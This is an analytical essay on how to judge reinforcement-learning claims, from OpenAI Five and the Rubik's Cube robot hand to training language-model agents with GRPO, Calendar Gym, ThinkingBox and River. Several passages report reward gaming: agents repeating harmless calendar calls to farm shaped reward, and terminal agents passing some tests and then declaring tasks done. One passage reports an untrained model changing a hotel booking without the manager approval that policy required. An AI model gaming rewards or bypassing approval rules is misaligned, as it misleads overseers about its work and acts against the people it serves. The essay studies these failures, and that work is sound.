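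This ablation also changed the discount on future rewards. With the usual setting, a win 45 minutes away would have counted for less than a millionth of its value, so the researchers gave the agent a much longer time horizon. The change was sensible, but the comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the shaped reward.

The lane penalty brought little benefit, and Berner and colleagues concede that it may have been unnecessary. But other randomisation remained in place and might have broken the habit the penalty was meant to break. The experiment also covered only early training, so the habit might have returned later without the penalty.

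The team spirit experiment shows that early training results can be misleading. Agents with a team spirit of 0 improved fastest at first, but agents with 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them. Researchers who had stopped the experiment early enough would have concluded that teammates should not share rewards.

The ablation most relevant to the 17-hero limit compared hero pools of different sizes. Early in training, the agent learned about 20% more slowly with 80 heroes than with 17, so it needed about 25% more training to reach the same rating. Berner and colleagues suggest that full-scale training with more heroes would need only modest extra training to reach a similar level of skill, but they warn that the slowdown could worsen later in training.

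To compare the agents fairly, the researchers tested all of them in games with the same five heroes. The experiment therefore shows how much more slowly an agent improved with those five when it also had to learn others, but not how well it played the other 75.

OpenAI had already tried a larger pool at full scale. It had seen very little slowdown going from 5 to 18 heroes and expected the same beyond that. But after several weeks of training with up to 25 heroes, the agent played them only about as well as a human at the 95th percentile. It was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the match. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a paper from the Chinese company Tencent, describes this attempt as unacceptably slow training with degraded performance. OpenAI described it more mildly and said that nobody had yet investigated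 the cause. The two experiments are hard to compare, since one trained new agents from the start and the other added heroes to an agent already expert with the old ones.

The researchers trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch in the final version of the environment, which was the closest they came to repeating the experiment at full scale. Training took two months and about a fifth of the original agent's computation, and Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the original. The original agent's skill was therefore not just the result of a lucky seed or its long history of changes. But both agents played under essentially the same restrictions, so Rerun's results are not evidence of how well either would play the full game.

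Rerun also revealed an interaction that the researchers might have missed by removing one change at a time. The original agent had received an item called Divine Rapier late in training, without obvious harm. When the item was available from the start, it could make the new agent's skill decline, and skill kept rising only after the researchers banned the item. They suspect that the item caused problems because team spirit was still low. A hero who dies drops the item, and an enemy can pick it up, which may have made the rewards too erratic to learn from.

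### One line-up in 4.6 billion

The 17 heroes are about 15% of the full pool, but they make up a far smaller share of the possible line-ups. The number of ways to choose five heroes for one team and five different ones for the other is

17 heroes: C(17, 5) × C(12, 5) = 4,900,896

117 heroes: C(117, 5) × C(112, 5) ≈ 2.25 × 10¹⁶

where C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five from n. Dividing one by the other shows that the 17-hero game contains about one in 4.6 billion of the full game's line-ups.

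This ratio measures the scope of the test, not how much harder the full game is. Someone who has only multiplied three-digit numbers already knows a method that works for ten-digit numbers. Similarly, an agent that has learned how each hero works may cope with combinations it has never seen. But one new hero with an ability the agent cannot handle might hurt its play more than a billion new combinations of familiar heroes.

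The ratio does show how much more thoroughly the agent could practise the restricted game than the full one. If each game lasts 45 minutes, 45,000 years of play is roughly 500 million games, or an average of about a hundred for each possible line-up from the 17-hero pool. The true average is uncertain, because game lengths vary and the hero pool changed during training. With all 117 heroes, the same amount of practice would cover at most about one line-up in 40 million, so the agent would have to rely much more on generalisation.

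The small pool also made choosing heroes easier. The agent's network could predict its chance of winning with any line-up, so the developers calculated this for all 4.9 million line-ups in advance. A program then picked the hero to which the opponents' best reply would do the least damage. Irpan (2019), in *openai finals*, points out that this shortcut would not work with the full pool. In the first game against OG, the agent's estimated chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG's first pick. The estimate was based on games the agent had played against itself, so it may not have been accurate for human opponents.

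### Opponents the agent had never met

Two wins against OG are weak evidence on their own, because a team evenly matched with OG would win both games a quarter of the time. But OpenAI Five had also won its previous ten games against professional teams, starting in October 2018. Some of these used preset line-ups or gave both teams the same heroes. In August 2018, an earlier version had lost four of its five games against professionals. OpenAI attributes the improvement to training with eight times as much computation.

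After the match, the OG player N0tail said that his team would certainly win at least one game out of five, and would win very reliably if they played fifty. Irpan, who quotes the remark, expected someone to find a strategy the agent could not handle. His expectation is reasonable because OG's players had built their careers on the full game, while the agent had trained only on the restricted version.

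OpenAI then let the public play against the agent from 18 to 21 April, partly to find out whether anyone could beat it reliably. The agent had trained only against copies of itself, so every human opponent was new to it, although the heroes and rules were the same as in training. Of the 3,193 teams that took part, 29 won at least one game.

| Games counted | Total | Won by OpenAI Five | Lost | Win rate |
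|---|---|---|---|---|
| All games | 7,257 | 7,215 | 42 | 99.4% |
| Without games that people abandoned | 4,117 | 4,075 | 42 | 99.0% |

The agent never abandoned a game, so Berner and colleagues counted all 3,140 abandoned games as wins for it. People often quit when they were losing, sometimes straight after hero selection, but a few probably left for technical or personal reasons. Excluding all abandoned games hardly changes the win rate. GamesBeat's *OpenAI Dota* mixes the two sets of figures, giving the 4,075 wins from the second row with the 99.4% win rate from the first.

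Both percentages describe the average opponent, and players of any skill could take part. They do not show whether someone could beat the agent reliably, which was OpenAI's question. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge et al., 2019) reports that one team won ten games in a row. That streak would have been practically impossible with the average 1% chance of winning each game, so the team must have been much better than average at beating this agent. GamesBeat reports that teams with at least one win won 24% of their games, which implies that they played about 175 games in total.

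Chollet cites the public matches as evidence that the agent was "very brittle", because players who were not champions found ways to beat it within days. The ten-game streak supports him, but 3,164 teams never won a game, so most people could not easily find or carry out such strategies. Giving strong teams many games each and tracking whether they improve would be a fairer way to measure the agent's weaknesses.

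### How far "superhuman" goes

Berner and colleagues reasonably defend many of the restrictions. They gave the agent data instead of images because they wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and because producing images for every training game would have multiplied the computation needed. They tried to include only information that a person could also obtain, and do not believe using data instead of images significantly biased the comparison with people. They also think the agent could eventually have played better without the scripts.

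The argument about scripts is plausible but untested. After the agent's losses in 2018, OpenAI's *The International 2018: Results* listed removing the last scripted logic among the improvements still needed, but the agent still used several scripts when it played OG. Replacing a script with learned control also did not always improve play immediately. When the developers let the network decide when to pay to revive a dead hero, it did worse than the script at first, and they had to introduce the new action gradually to keep the agent from losing skill.

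Canaan and colleagues describe objections to how the agent saw and controlled the game. It could see the health of every visible unit at once and aim at a target without moving a mouse. It reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with a typical human visual reaction time of about 250. Mike Cook, an AI researcher they cite, noticed that earlier versions interrupted spells and coordinated attacks in ways that seemed impossible for people. Some of the agent's advantage may therefore have come from speed and precision instead of strategy.

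Canaan and colleagues nevertheless defend the use of game data. They argue that requiring agents to play from images would delay progress on games until computer vision was essentially solved, even though recognising pixels is not what makes expert play interesting. They conclude that a completely fair contest between a person and a machine is impossible. Claims about the result should mention the differences that could have affected who won, but the lack of complete fairness is no reason to dismiss it.

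Chollet raises the more basic objection that OpenAI Five did not even generalise to Dota 2, because it could play only a fraction of the heroes. This is a strong objection to calling the agent superhuman at Dota 2 as people normally play it, but a weaker one to calling it superhuman at the restricted game. Even in the restricted game, beating the champions twice does not show that the agent would beat every team, or the same champions after they had practised.

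Berner and colleagues also suggest that their methods could solve any continuous two-team, zero-sum environment that developers can simulate at a large enough scale. They present this as a hypothesis, and one game is not enough to establish it. Tencent's system for a similar game, Honor of Kings, played 40 heroes and won 95.2% of 42 matches against professionals, which shows that reinforcement learning can handle a larger hero pool. But its developers first trained separate networks on fixed line-ups, then combined them into one, and designed new rewards for the game, so their success is not evidence that OpenAI's method would work elsewhere without new human design.

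*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) words the achievement more carefully, as a win over the world champions in a "simplified version of Dota 2". A fuller claim that fits the evidence would be:

In April 2019, OpenAI Five, a policy trained by self-play with shaped rewards, won both its games against the reigning world champions in a version of Dota 2 with 17 of the 117 heroes and without four items. It received game data instead of images, and scripts handled its purchases, ability upgrades and courier. It also won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, or 99.0% when abandoned games are excluded, although one team beat it ten times in a row. It was not tested in the full game.

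## Applying the checks to language-model agents

OpenAI Five started with no knowledge of Dota 2, so its skill came from practice and from the people who designed that practice. A language-model agent learns from an enormous amount of text before it practises booking hotel rooms or fixing software. Anyone judging its success has to separate the effects of that earlier learning from those of the simplified environment and the shaped reward.

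### How the training works

Developers usually train these agents in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict text. In *supervised fine-tuning*, it learns to imitate examples of good work. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, it attempts tasks and a program checks the results, for example by comparing a maths answer with the correct one or running tests on code.

The state is everything the model has read and written during the task, an action is its next message or command, and the policy is the model. A surrounding program called the *harness* carries out the commands and returns the results.

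One common algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt each task several times and compares the attempts with one another:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Training then makes the text of the successful attempts more likely and the text of the failed ones less likely.

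If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has only about an 8% chance of at least one success in a group of eight. This is the sparse-reward problem again, and developers respond with the same kinds of changes as in games and robotics. For an agent that manages calendars, they might look like this:

| Change | Calendar example | Usually in force during the test? | What it can hide |
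|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared tools | A ready-made operation for adding a meeting | Yes | Whether the agent could use the calendar's ordinary screens |
| Clean sandbox | A private copy of the database, reset before every attempt | Yes | How the agent copes with outages or other people's changes |
| Explicit instructions | The request includes the calendar's exact identifier | Yes | Whether the agent can work out which calendar is meant |
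| Tasks filtered for difficulty | Only requests the model sometimes gets right | Depends on the test | Performance on the tasks left out |
| Partial credit | Half the reward for inviting half the guests | No | Whether the agent has learned to stop early |
| Rewards for format or steps | A bonus for checking the calendar first | No | Whether the rewarded habit helps |

ToolGym, a set of tests and training data for tool-using agents, addresses the second row by running long tasks in which tools can fail.

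The inventory should also include the automatic check, because it can accept wrong answers and reject right ones. In *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the task is to turn a question into a database query. The usual check runs the query and compares its output with the expected output, but two queries with different meanings can return the same rows from a particular database.

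A check can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes a project in which a model learned to paint by writing code. When a painting took too long to render or the scoring service was down, the attempt received a zero, as if the painting were bad. The developer fixed this by leaving those attempts out of the group.

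### Calendar Gym and the missing identifier

Calendar Gym shows how much a single simplification can matter. Turing, a company that sells training environments, built it for OpenEnv, an open-source framework from Meta and Hugging Face. According to Turing's *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026), the agent can use more than 25 operations for listing calendars, creating events and changing who has access. It cannot see other users' private calendars. Each session has its own database, and a query on it checks whether the agent did what was asked.

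In one scenario, the agent had to give Alice access to Bob's project calendar. It succeeded 89% of the time when the request contained the calendar's identifier and 41% of the time when the request described the calendar in ordinary language.

Turing does not name the model or report the number of attempts. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the gap, because even with only 20 independent attempts at each version, its estimated range would be roughly 22 to 74 percentage points. It is less clear how widely the result applies. Turing lists the figures under this one scenario, but the Agentic AI Foundation, which repeats them as roughly 90% and 40%, refers to "tasks" in the plural.

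Without the identifier, the agent has to look up Bob's calendars and choose the right one before it can change the permissions. Turing reports that agents picked the first match without checking it, repeated the same lookups or invented identifiers. If changing the permissions works 89% of the time once the agent has the right calendar, the agent must have found that calendar in about 46% of attempts, since 0.46 × 0.89 ≈ 0.41. On that assumption, supplying the identifier removed the harder part of the task.

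Supplying an explicit identifier restricts the task, because the identifier is still present during the test. The 89% figure supports a claim that the agent can grant access to a calendar when given its identifier, which may be all a developer needs if another program supplies the identifiers. The 41% figure is the relevant one for an assistant that takes requests from people.

A low score on the ordinary-language version can also result from an ambiguous request. If Bob has a development calendar and a personal one, "Bob's calendar" could mean either, and the agent's best response is to ask which. A test that doesn't allow questions would score that response as a failure. The tester should confirm that each description fits exactly one calendar, or provide a simulated user who can answer questions.

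Turing's example of a database check tests only for a record that makes Alice a "writer" or "owner" of the project calendar, so an agent that also gave her access to all of Bob's other calendars would still pass.

The example code for a shaped reward has a more serious fault, because an agent can score higher by repeating a harmless call than by completing the task. Every successful tool call earns 1, a failed call loses 0.5, and each of the first four steps earns an extra 0.2. Calls that edit existing records earn another 0.1, and calls that create new ones lose 0.1. An agent that looks up the calendar, checks its permissions and adds Alice earns 3.5 and finishes. An agent that lists the calendars 20 times earns 20.8 without changing anything, much as the bicycle agent collected rewards by riding in circles. The code is only an illustration, but anyone who trains with it should first move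 the main reward to the database check at the end.

### Rebuilding environments around weaknesses

Filtering tasks by difficulty is sensible with GRPO, because the model learns nothing from tasks it always solves or always fails. If the test tasks are unfiltered, the filter only helps with training.

EnvHarness (2026) rebuilds environments around an agent's weaknesses. This could make practice more efficient, but it complicates later tests in the same environments. These environments are part of the development set because the agent's earlier failures determined what they contain, so success in them shows that the agent has overcome the weaknesses somebody looked for.

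Retesting an agent only on the tasks it failed can also make it appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 200 tasks. It tries each task once and fails about 100 of them. If a developer retests it on just those 100, it will solve about 50, so its score on them rises from 0% to 50% without any training.

Environments built around agent A's weaknesses can also bias comparisons with agent B. B will probably look better than A before A trains in them, and worse afterwards. To measure the benefit of training fairly, the developer can set aside ordinary tasks before first rebuilding the environments, then test both agents on those tasks. Searching A for weaknesses again after training would show whether it has fewer or just different ones.

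### ThinkingBox: a reward for the final state

Microsoft's ThinkingBox uses a stricter check than the one in the Calendar Gym example. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes 507 office tasks in five areas: retail, hotel bookings, car insurance, and staff support at a bank and at a consulting firm. The agent talks to a simulated customer or employee, consults the company's policy and uses tools to change records. It scores 1 if every check passes at the end and 0 otherwise. The checks compare the final database with the correct one, so any missing, wrong or extra change counts as failure. The agent may take any route and gets no credit for individual steps.

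The team trained Qwen3.8-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download, for 50 steps of GRPO. According to PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of the release, training used 187 other tasks, chosen because the untrained model sometimes solved them and sometimes failed. The researchers then ran both versions of the model 20 times on each of the 507 benchmark tasks:

| Measure | Before | After |
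|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts, out of 10,140 | 5,242 (51.7%) | 6,163 (60.8%) |
| Tasks solved in all 20 attempts | 38 (7.5%) | 107 (21.1%) |
| Tasks solved at least once | 453 (89.3%) | 446 (88.0%) |

The second row improved by far the most in relative terms. This pattern appears when a model becomes more consistent at tasks it could already do. If its success rate on a task rises from 90% to 98%, the chance that 20 attempts all succeed rises from 12% to 67%.

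In an example from *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026), a traveller asks to change a $1,450 hotel booking, which company policy allows only with a manager's approval. The untrained model made the change anyway in 15 of 20 attempts. After training, the model left the booking and payments alone in all 20 attempts, and according to PyTorchKR, all the records were correct in 19 of them.

The comparison with other models depends on the measure. Li and colleagues report that the trained model had a higher average success rate than OpenAI's much larger GPT-6 Astra, 60.8% against 58.3%. But GPT-6 Astra solved 231 tasks in all 20 attempts, more than twice as many as the trained model did. A company that needs the same request handled correctly every time would prefer GPT-6 Astra.

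Two figures for a measure with the same name may not be comparable. The paper reports that the untrained model solved 10.93% of tasks 20 times out of 20, whereas the count of 38 tasks gives 7.5%. PyTorchKR reports that the team recalculated the repeated-attempt figures from the same records after the paper came out. The table uses the recalculated figures for both versions of the model.

The gain ranged from about 4 points in retail to 15 in bank support. It was measured on tasks the model had not trained on, but the project's own materials are inconsistent about how unfamiliar those tasks were. PyTorchKR found that the announcement called the benchmark out-of-distribution, while the code's documentation described new tasks from the same kinds of workflow and explicitly made no out-of-distribution claim. The 187 training tasks are not public, so outsiders cannot check the benchmark for near-copies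 of them. The safer claim is that training helped with new tasks of a familiar kind.

On 477 of the 507 tasks, the check examines only the records, so an agent could make the right change, describe it wrongly to the customer and still pass, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The simulated customer always cooperates and never changes its mind, so the benchmark does not test difficult conversations either.

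### River: a penalty for going in circles

A reward for the final state gives the same credit to every step of a successful attempt, including the pointless ones. River, a training recipe from Salesforce and Carnegie Mellon University, adds feedback on the steps. Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) developed it for agents that type commands into a computer's terminal, and describe it in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*.

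The filtering began with TMax, a collection of about 15,000 artificial environments. Written criteria were used to look for faults, such as checks that were too weak or did not match the instructions, and more than 60% of the environments had at least one. Any task that GPT-5.4 failed twice was also removed, which left about 3,500. The filtering makes the reward more accurate but also removes tasks that are merely hard.

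The recipe then subtracts 0.05 from the advantage of any turn in which both the command and its result closely resemble those of an earlier turn. The penalty applies only to the repeated turns, so the other turns in a successful attempt still get credit.

Yao and colleagues first looked for habits associated with success and found that successful agents checked their work before finishing and seldom repeated themselves. Rewarding checking made the agents check more often but did not improve their performance. Penalising repetition did improve performance. A habit can be common in successful attempts without causing them to succeed, so a process reward needs its own ablation.

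These are average scores over four benchmarks for models with about 8 billion parameters:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before further training | 5.7 |
| River, supervised fine-tuning only | 12.5 |
| River, with reinforcement learning | 19.4 |
| OpenThinker-8B-RL | 17.8 |
| TMax-RL-8B | 14.6 |

The second row is the right baseline for measuring the effect of reinforcement learning. If we compared the final model with the original one, we would attribute all 13.7 points to reinforcement learning, although supervised fine-tuning accounts for about half. River's lead of 1.6 points over OpenThinker could be chance, because each score is an average of only three seeds, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.7. The models also used different harnesses and fine-tuning data.

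The four benchmarks were not completely held out, because Yao and colleagues used average scores on them to decide which of the two habits to include in the recipe. One choice between two options leaks little information, but a lead this small would be more convincing on a benchmark that was not used to make that choice.

In another experiment, Yao and colleagues trained models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on the filtered environments, without the earlier fine-tuning stage. They report that the gains from reinforcement learning were on average 106% larger than TMax's on one benchmark and 30% larger on another. The percentages compare improvements, so a gain of 10.3 points would count as 106% larger than a gain of 5. The TMax scores came from the TMax team's own report, and Yao and colleagues had changed some of the set-up, including where the environments ran. Some of the difference may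 therefore be unrelated to filtering.

The best evidence of transfer comes from a controlled experiment on about 300 held-out tasks in eight areas. One model trained on all eight areas and another only on debugging and system administration:

| Training | All held-out tasks | Data tasks | Numerical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 32.3% | 29.2% | 45.5% |
| Plus reinforcement learning in two areas | 49.2% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
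| Plus reinforcement learning in all eight | 53.9% | 56.9% | 69.7% |

Training in two areas produced more than three-quarters of the overall gain, and it helped with data and numerical tasks that the model had not practised. *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym* (2026), however, states that reinforcement learning on narrow tasks generalises poorly to new tools and workflows. Both may be right, since all eight areas in the River experiment used the same terminal and came from the same filtered collection, so the agent faced new problems but used familiar tools.

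Partial credit worked badly in one of the team's early experiments. Half the reward depended on the share of tests passed and the other half on passing all of them. An agent that passed eight of ten tests therefore earned 0.4, and one that passed all ten earned 1. A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of examples earned increasing reward in training, but its benchmark performance fell. It had learned to pass some of the tests and then declare the task done. The environments were unfiltered, so weak checks may also have contributed. A model fine-tuned on more varied examples improved with the same partial credit, so the reward's effect again depended on the model being trained.

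### Why a control reward is needed

A language model's scores can rise after reinforcement learning even if it learned nothing from the information in the reward, because training can also teach it to put its answer in the expected format, finish before it reaches the length limit or rely more on a method it already uses often. To measure these effects, researchers can repeat the training with the same tasks, settings and number of steps, but with a reward that carries no information about whether the answer is right.

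In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with correct rewards and, as controls, with random rewards and rewards for wrong answers. On 500 standard problems, correct rewards raised the model's score by about 29 percentage points, random rewards by about 21, and rewards for wrong answers by about 24. The information in the correct rewards therefore added only about 8 points beyond the random control.

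The effect of uninformative rewards depended on the base model. They often failed to help Llama and OLMo models. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B worked through about 65% of problems by writing code, although it could not run it. It did better on those problems than on the rest, and training raised the share above 90%, even with uninformative rewards.

Random rewards can push a model in a consistent direction because GRPO, like PPO, clips its updates. Shao and colleagues argue that this limit on each update favours text the model was already likely to produce, which helps when that text tends to be good. When they removed the clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved the model.

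Two replies offered other explanations. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Mingqi Wu and colleagues (2025) suspected that the model had seen the test problems in pretraining. When given the first 60% of each problem's text, it completed the rest word for word in about 55% of cases, compared with about 4% for a Llama model. It completed none of the problems published after its release. They then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in any training data. The model improved steadily on these problems when trained with correct rewards, but not with random or wrong ones.

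The second reply concerned weak baselines. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak et al., 2025) compared the starting scores in several papers with scores the same models had achieved elsewhere. In some papers, the model was tested before reinforcement learning with an unsuitable prompt or settings, which made its starting score too low and the later gain too large. Part of that gain may have come from the model learning to handle the test's format.

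The explanations can all be true at once, and each is a reason to include a control. The simplest control assigns rewards by coin flip. A stricter one shuffles the real rewards within each group of attempts, which keeps the number of successes the same but breaks their connection with the answers. A third rewards only the correct format. A fair comparison also requires testing the untrained model with a prompt that explains the format and includes a few worked examples.

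Such a control would help explain River's results in areas it wasn't trained on. The model may have learned better ways of working from accurate checks, as Yao and colleagues believe, or it may just have become more used to the harness. Training with shuffled rewards would give it the same amount of practice with the harness, so any extra gain from the real rewards would support the first explanation.

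### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Even when a model improves more than every control, it may be solving problems it could not solve before, or it may be solving more consistently the problems it sometimes solved before, which researchers call *sharpening*. Researchers usually distinguish the two using *pass@k*, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for sharpening in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* According to PyTorchKR's summary, trained models beat their base models when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but the base models won when k was large. Yue, Chen and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning came from the base model and stayed within its limits.

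The ThinkingBox results follow the same pattern, with more successes overall but slightly fewer tasks solved at least once. The ThinkingBox paper suggests that training concentrated the model on approaches that work repeatedly, at the cost of some rarer ones. But the decline of seven tasks is weak evidence of this. A model that solves a task 5% of the time has a 36% chance of failing all 20 attempts, so a few tasks would enter or leave the count by chance. The totals also don't show whether the trained model solved any of the 54 tasks that the untrained one never did.

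By contrast, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer than usual in *ProRL* and found that it could solve some tasks the base model had failed on every attempt. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They invented functions that rearrange or change strings of letters, so the model cannot have learned combinations of them in pretraining. They first taught the model each function separately. After reinforcement learning on combinations of two functions, it could handle longer combinations that it had never practised. Imitating correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect.

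River's results fall between the two positions. Yao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 record which of 60 basic skills, such as installing a package or running tests, their agent used on 589 tasks before and after reinforcement learning. Skills that were rare before training stayed rare, and those that had appeared together mostly still did (a correlation of 0.83). But training changed which skills the agent used on which task. When tasks were compared by the skills used on them, their similarities before and after training had a correlation of only 0.27. Yao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches an agent to choose and combine skills it already has, but their analysis could not detect any skill missing from the list, which was drawn up in advance.

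Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and a model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the whole task about once in a million attempts, which is too rare to be useful. Under pass@k with a large enough k, the model can already do the task, but a test with a few hundred attempts would almost certainly show no successes, making the task look impossible for the model. If training raised the success rate on the whole task to 50%, one researcher could call that sharpening and another a new ability, even if they agreed on every measurement.

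Large values of k cause another problem in mathematics, where many answers are short numbers. Given hundreds of attempts, the base model can get some of them right through faulty reasoning or luck, which makes it look more capable than it is. This affects ThinkingBox less, because guessing rarely produces a whole set of correct records.

Evidence up to late 2026 suggests that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the model can already do and what the training tasks require. Short training on tasks that the model already sometimes solves, as in ThinkingBox, seems mainly to improve reliability. Training that requires the model to combine known skills in new ways can produce abilities that the base model did not have in practice. No comparable experiment has shown that reinforcement learning with automatic checks can supply basic knowledge that the model lacked, and River's results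 suggest that such knowledge is better taught beforehand.

### Which tasks are unseen?

Developers know every level a game agent has trained on, but they often cannot tell whether a language model's pretraining text included something similar to the tasks they kept out of reinforcement learning. Calendar Gym's tools copy the interface of Google Calendar, whose instructions are public, so a model may know the tools before its first attempt. ThinkingBox's companies and records are fictional, but tasks such as returning a purchase are familiar from everyday life. The 14 models tested without ThinkingBox training averaged 59% in retail and 33% in car insurance, and Li and colleagues suggest that familiarity with shopping may explain the difference.

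The same prior knowledge makes transfer more plausible for language models than for game agents. A language model's training text covers managers, approvals and refunds in many settings, so a model that learns to check for approval when booking hotels could well do the same with expense claims. Similar background knowledge helped people cope with the altered Atari games.

This kind of transfer depends on what the model learned before reinforcement learning. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the same model on equal numbers of examples, one set narrow and the other varied. The copies scored about the same before reinforcement learning, but the one trained on varied examples was clearly better afterwards. A claim about a training method should therefore name the model and its earlier training, because the same rewards and environments may improve another model much less.

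Testing the model on the same held-out tasks before and after reinforcement learning removes some of the uncertainty, since both versions had the same pretraining. But the experiments with random rewards suggest that training can also make a model better at recalling answers it has already seen. To rule that out, researchers need tasks written after pretraining ended or, as with the arithmetic problems, generated for the test.

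## Reporting the changes and wording the claim

Readers can't judge a result without knowing what the developers changed, and many papers leave this out. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving and examined ten of them closely. The review looked for four facts in each: the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the length of a time step. Only one of the ten gave all four. For the other nine, Knox and colleagues had to write to the authors for the missing information.

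Leaving out even the time step can make a paper hard to interpret. Eight of the ten papers used a discount of 0.99, but their time steps ranged from 33 milliseconds to two seconds. With steps of 0.1 seconds, a reward one minute away counts for 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.2%, of its value. With the same discount and steps of 0.4 seconds, it counts for 22%.

Eight groups of authors explained how they designed their rewards, and all eight used trial and error, which risks fitting the reward to one learner. Eight of the ten papers included shaped rewards, such as a penalty for changing lanes. None of these eight separated the shaping from the rewards for real outcomes, and only three reported the return.

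These are small numbers from one field, and the papers are old. A newer audit, *SoK* (2026), reviews 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity and uses altered environments to measure the effects of common mistakes. It lists the papers but deliberately does not reveal which mistakes each one contains, so anyone relying on one of them still has to check it for mistakes.

### Eight checks for a reward

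Knox and colleagues turned their review into eight checks for reward functions. A reward that fails any of the first four has a fault, while failing any of the others is a warning.

| Check | Example of a failure in driving |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | A penalty for changing lanes discourages moving away from an erratic driver |
| Wrong order of preference | A trip that ends in a crash earns more than staying parked |
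| Wrong tolerance of risk | Driving earns more than staying parked even if the car crashes very often |
| Loopholes an agent can learn | The car drives in circles to collect the reward for progress repeatedly |
| Missing outcomes | Nothing in the reward reflects the passengers' comfort |
| Outcomes counted twice | Separate penalties for collisions and repair costs both cover damage to the car |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusts the reward until one algorithm learns well |
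| Incomplete description | The paper does not give the time step |

The second check takes simple arithmetic. One reward in the review gives the agent 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts at most 0.00002 for collision damage. A car that crashes halfway through a one-kilometre trip earns about 500 points, and a parked car earns none. Of the nine rewards that Knox and colleagues could test this way, seven gave crashing a higher return than staying parked. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where a crash does no real harm.

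To check the tolerance of risk, Knox and colleagues calculate how often a car could crash before driving became no better than staying parked. In their invented example, a trip that ends in a crash halfway has a return of −10, staying parked has −5, and a successful trip has 10. If *p* is the share of trips that succeed, driving and parking are equally good when

−5 = 10p − 10(1 − p)

This gives p = 0.25, or one successful trip for every three crashes. If a full trip is one kilometre and a failed trip covers half of that, the car drives about 0.83 kilometres per crash, a third of a kilometre on successful trips and half a kilometre on the failed one. A car that crashed once per kilometre would therefore get more reward by driving than by staying parked.

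Knox and colleagues roughly estimated how often a drunk American aged 16 or 17 crashes. Even under the strictest of the nine published driving rewards, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often would score higher by driving than by staying parked.

A stricter reward can make learning harder. To require 100,000 kilometres between crashes in the invented example, the developer would have to lower the return for a crash from −10 to about −1.5 million. An unskilled agent might then learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. The developer can then report the smaller initial penalty as a training aid.

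### Did the robot hand solve the Rubik's Cube?

Even a team that discloses its methods can choose a misleading title. In October 2019, OpenAI published a paper and a blog post, both titled *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. The paper (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) explains that a conventional program, the Kociemba solver, worked out the moves. Reinforcement learning in simulation produced the policy that moved the fingers, and a separately trained neural network located the cube from camera images. Liang and Kurenkov point out in *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand* that the blog post also disclosed the solver.

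The hand also had help from a motion-capture system that tracked its fingertips and, in most tests, from sensors inside the cube that measured the angle of each face. The hand turned only the top face, which was far easier than turning the others, so it had to flip the cube to bring each new face to the top.

Akkaya and colleagues ran ten trials per policy, all with the same sequence of moves. In each trial, the hand had to scramble a solved cube, which is as difficult as solving a scrambled one and spared the staff from scrambling the cube beforehand. The full sequence had 26 quarter turns, the most that solving any scrambled cube can require, and 17 flips.

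| Policy | How it sensed the faces | Half the sequence | Full sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy, after months of training | Sensors in the cube | 60% | 20% |
| The same policy | Cameras only | 20% | 0% |
| Two-week policies, with manual or automatic randomisation | Sensors in the cube | 0% | 0% |

The 60% and 20% in the first row come from the same ten trials, so they are not separate tests on easy and hard scrambles. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%.

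The researchers credit much of the success to *automatic domain randomisation*, which varies properties of the simulation, such as friction, over a range that widens as the agent improves. But they also changed the network, the simulation and the settings during the best policy's months of training. In the like-for-like comparison, a policy trained for two weeks with automatic randomisation averaged 3.8 turns and flips, against 1.8 with manual randomisation. The evidence is stronger for an easier task, turning a plain block to a requested position, where the averages were 13.3 and 2.7 successes in a row, out of a possible 50.

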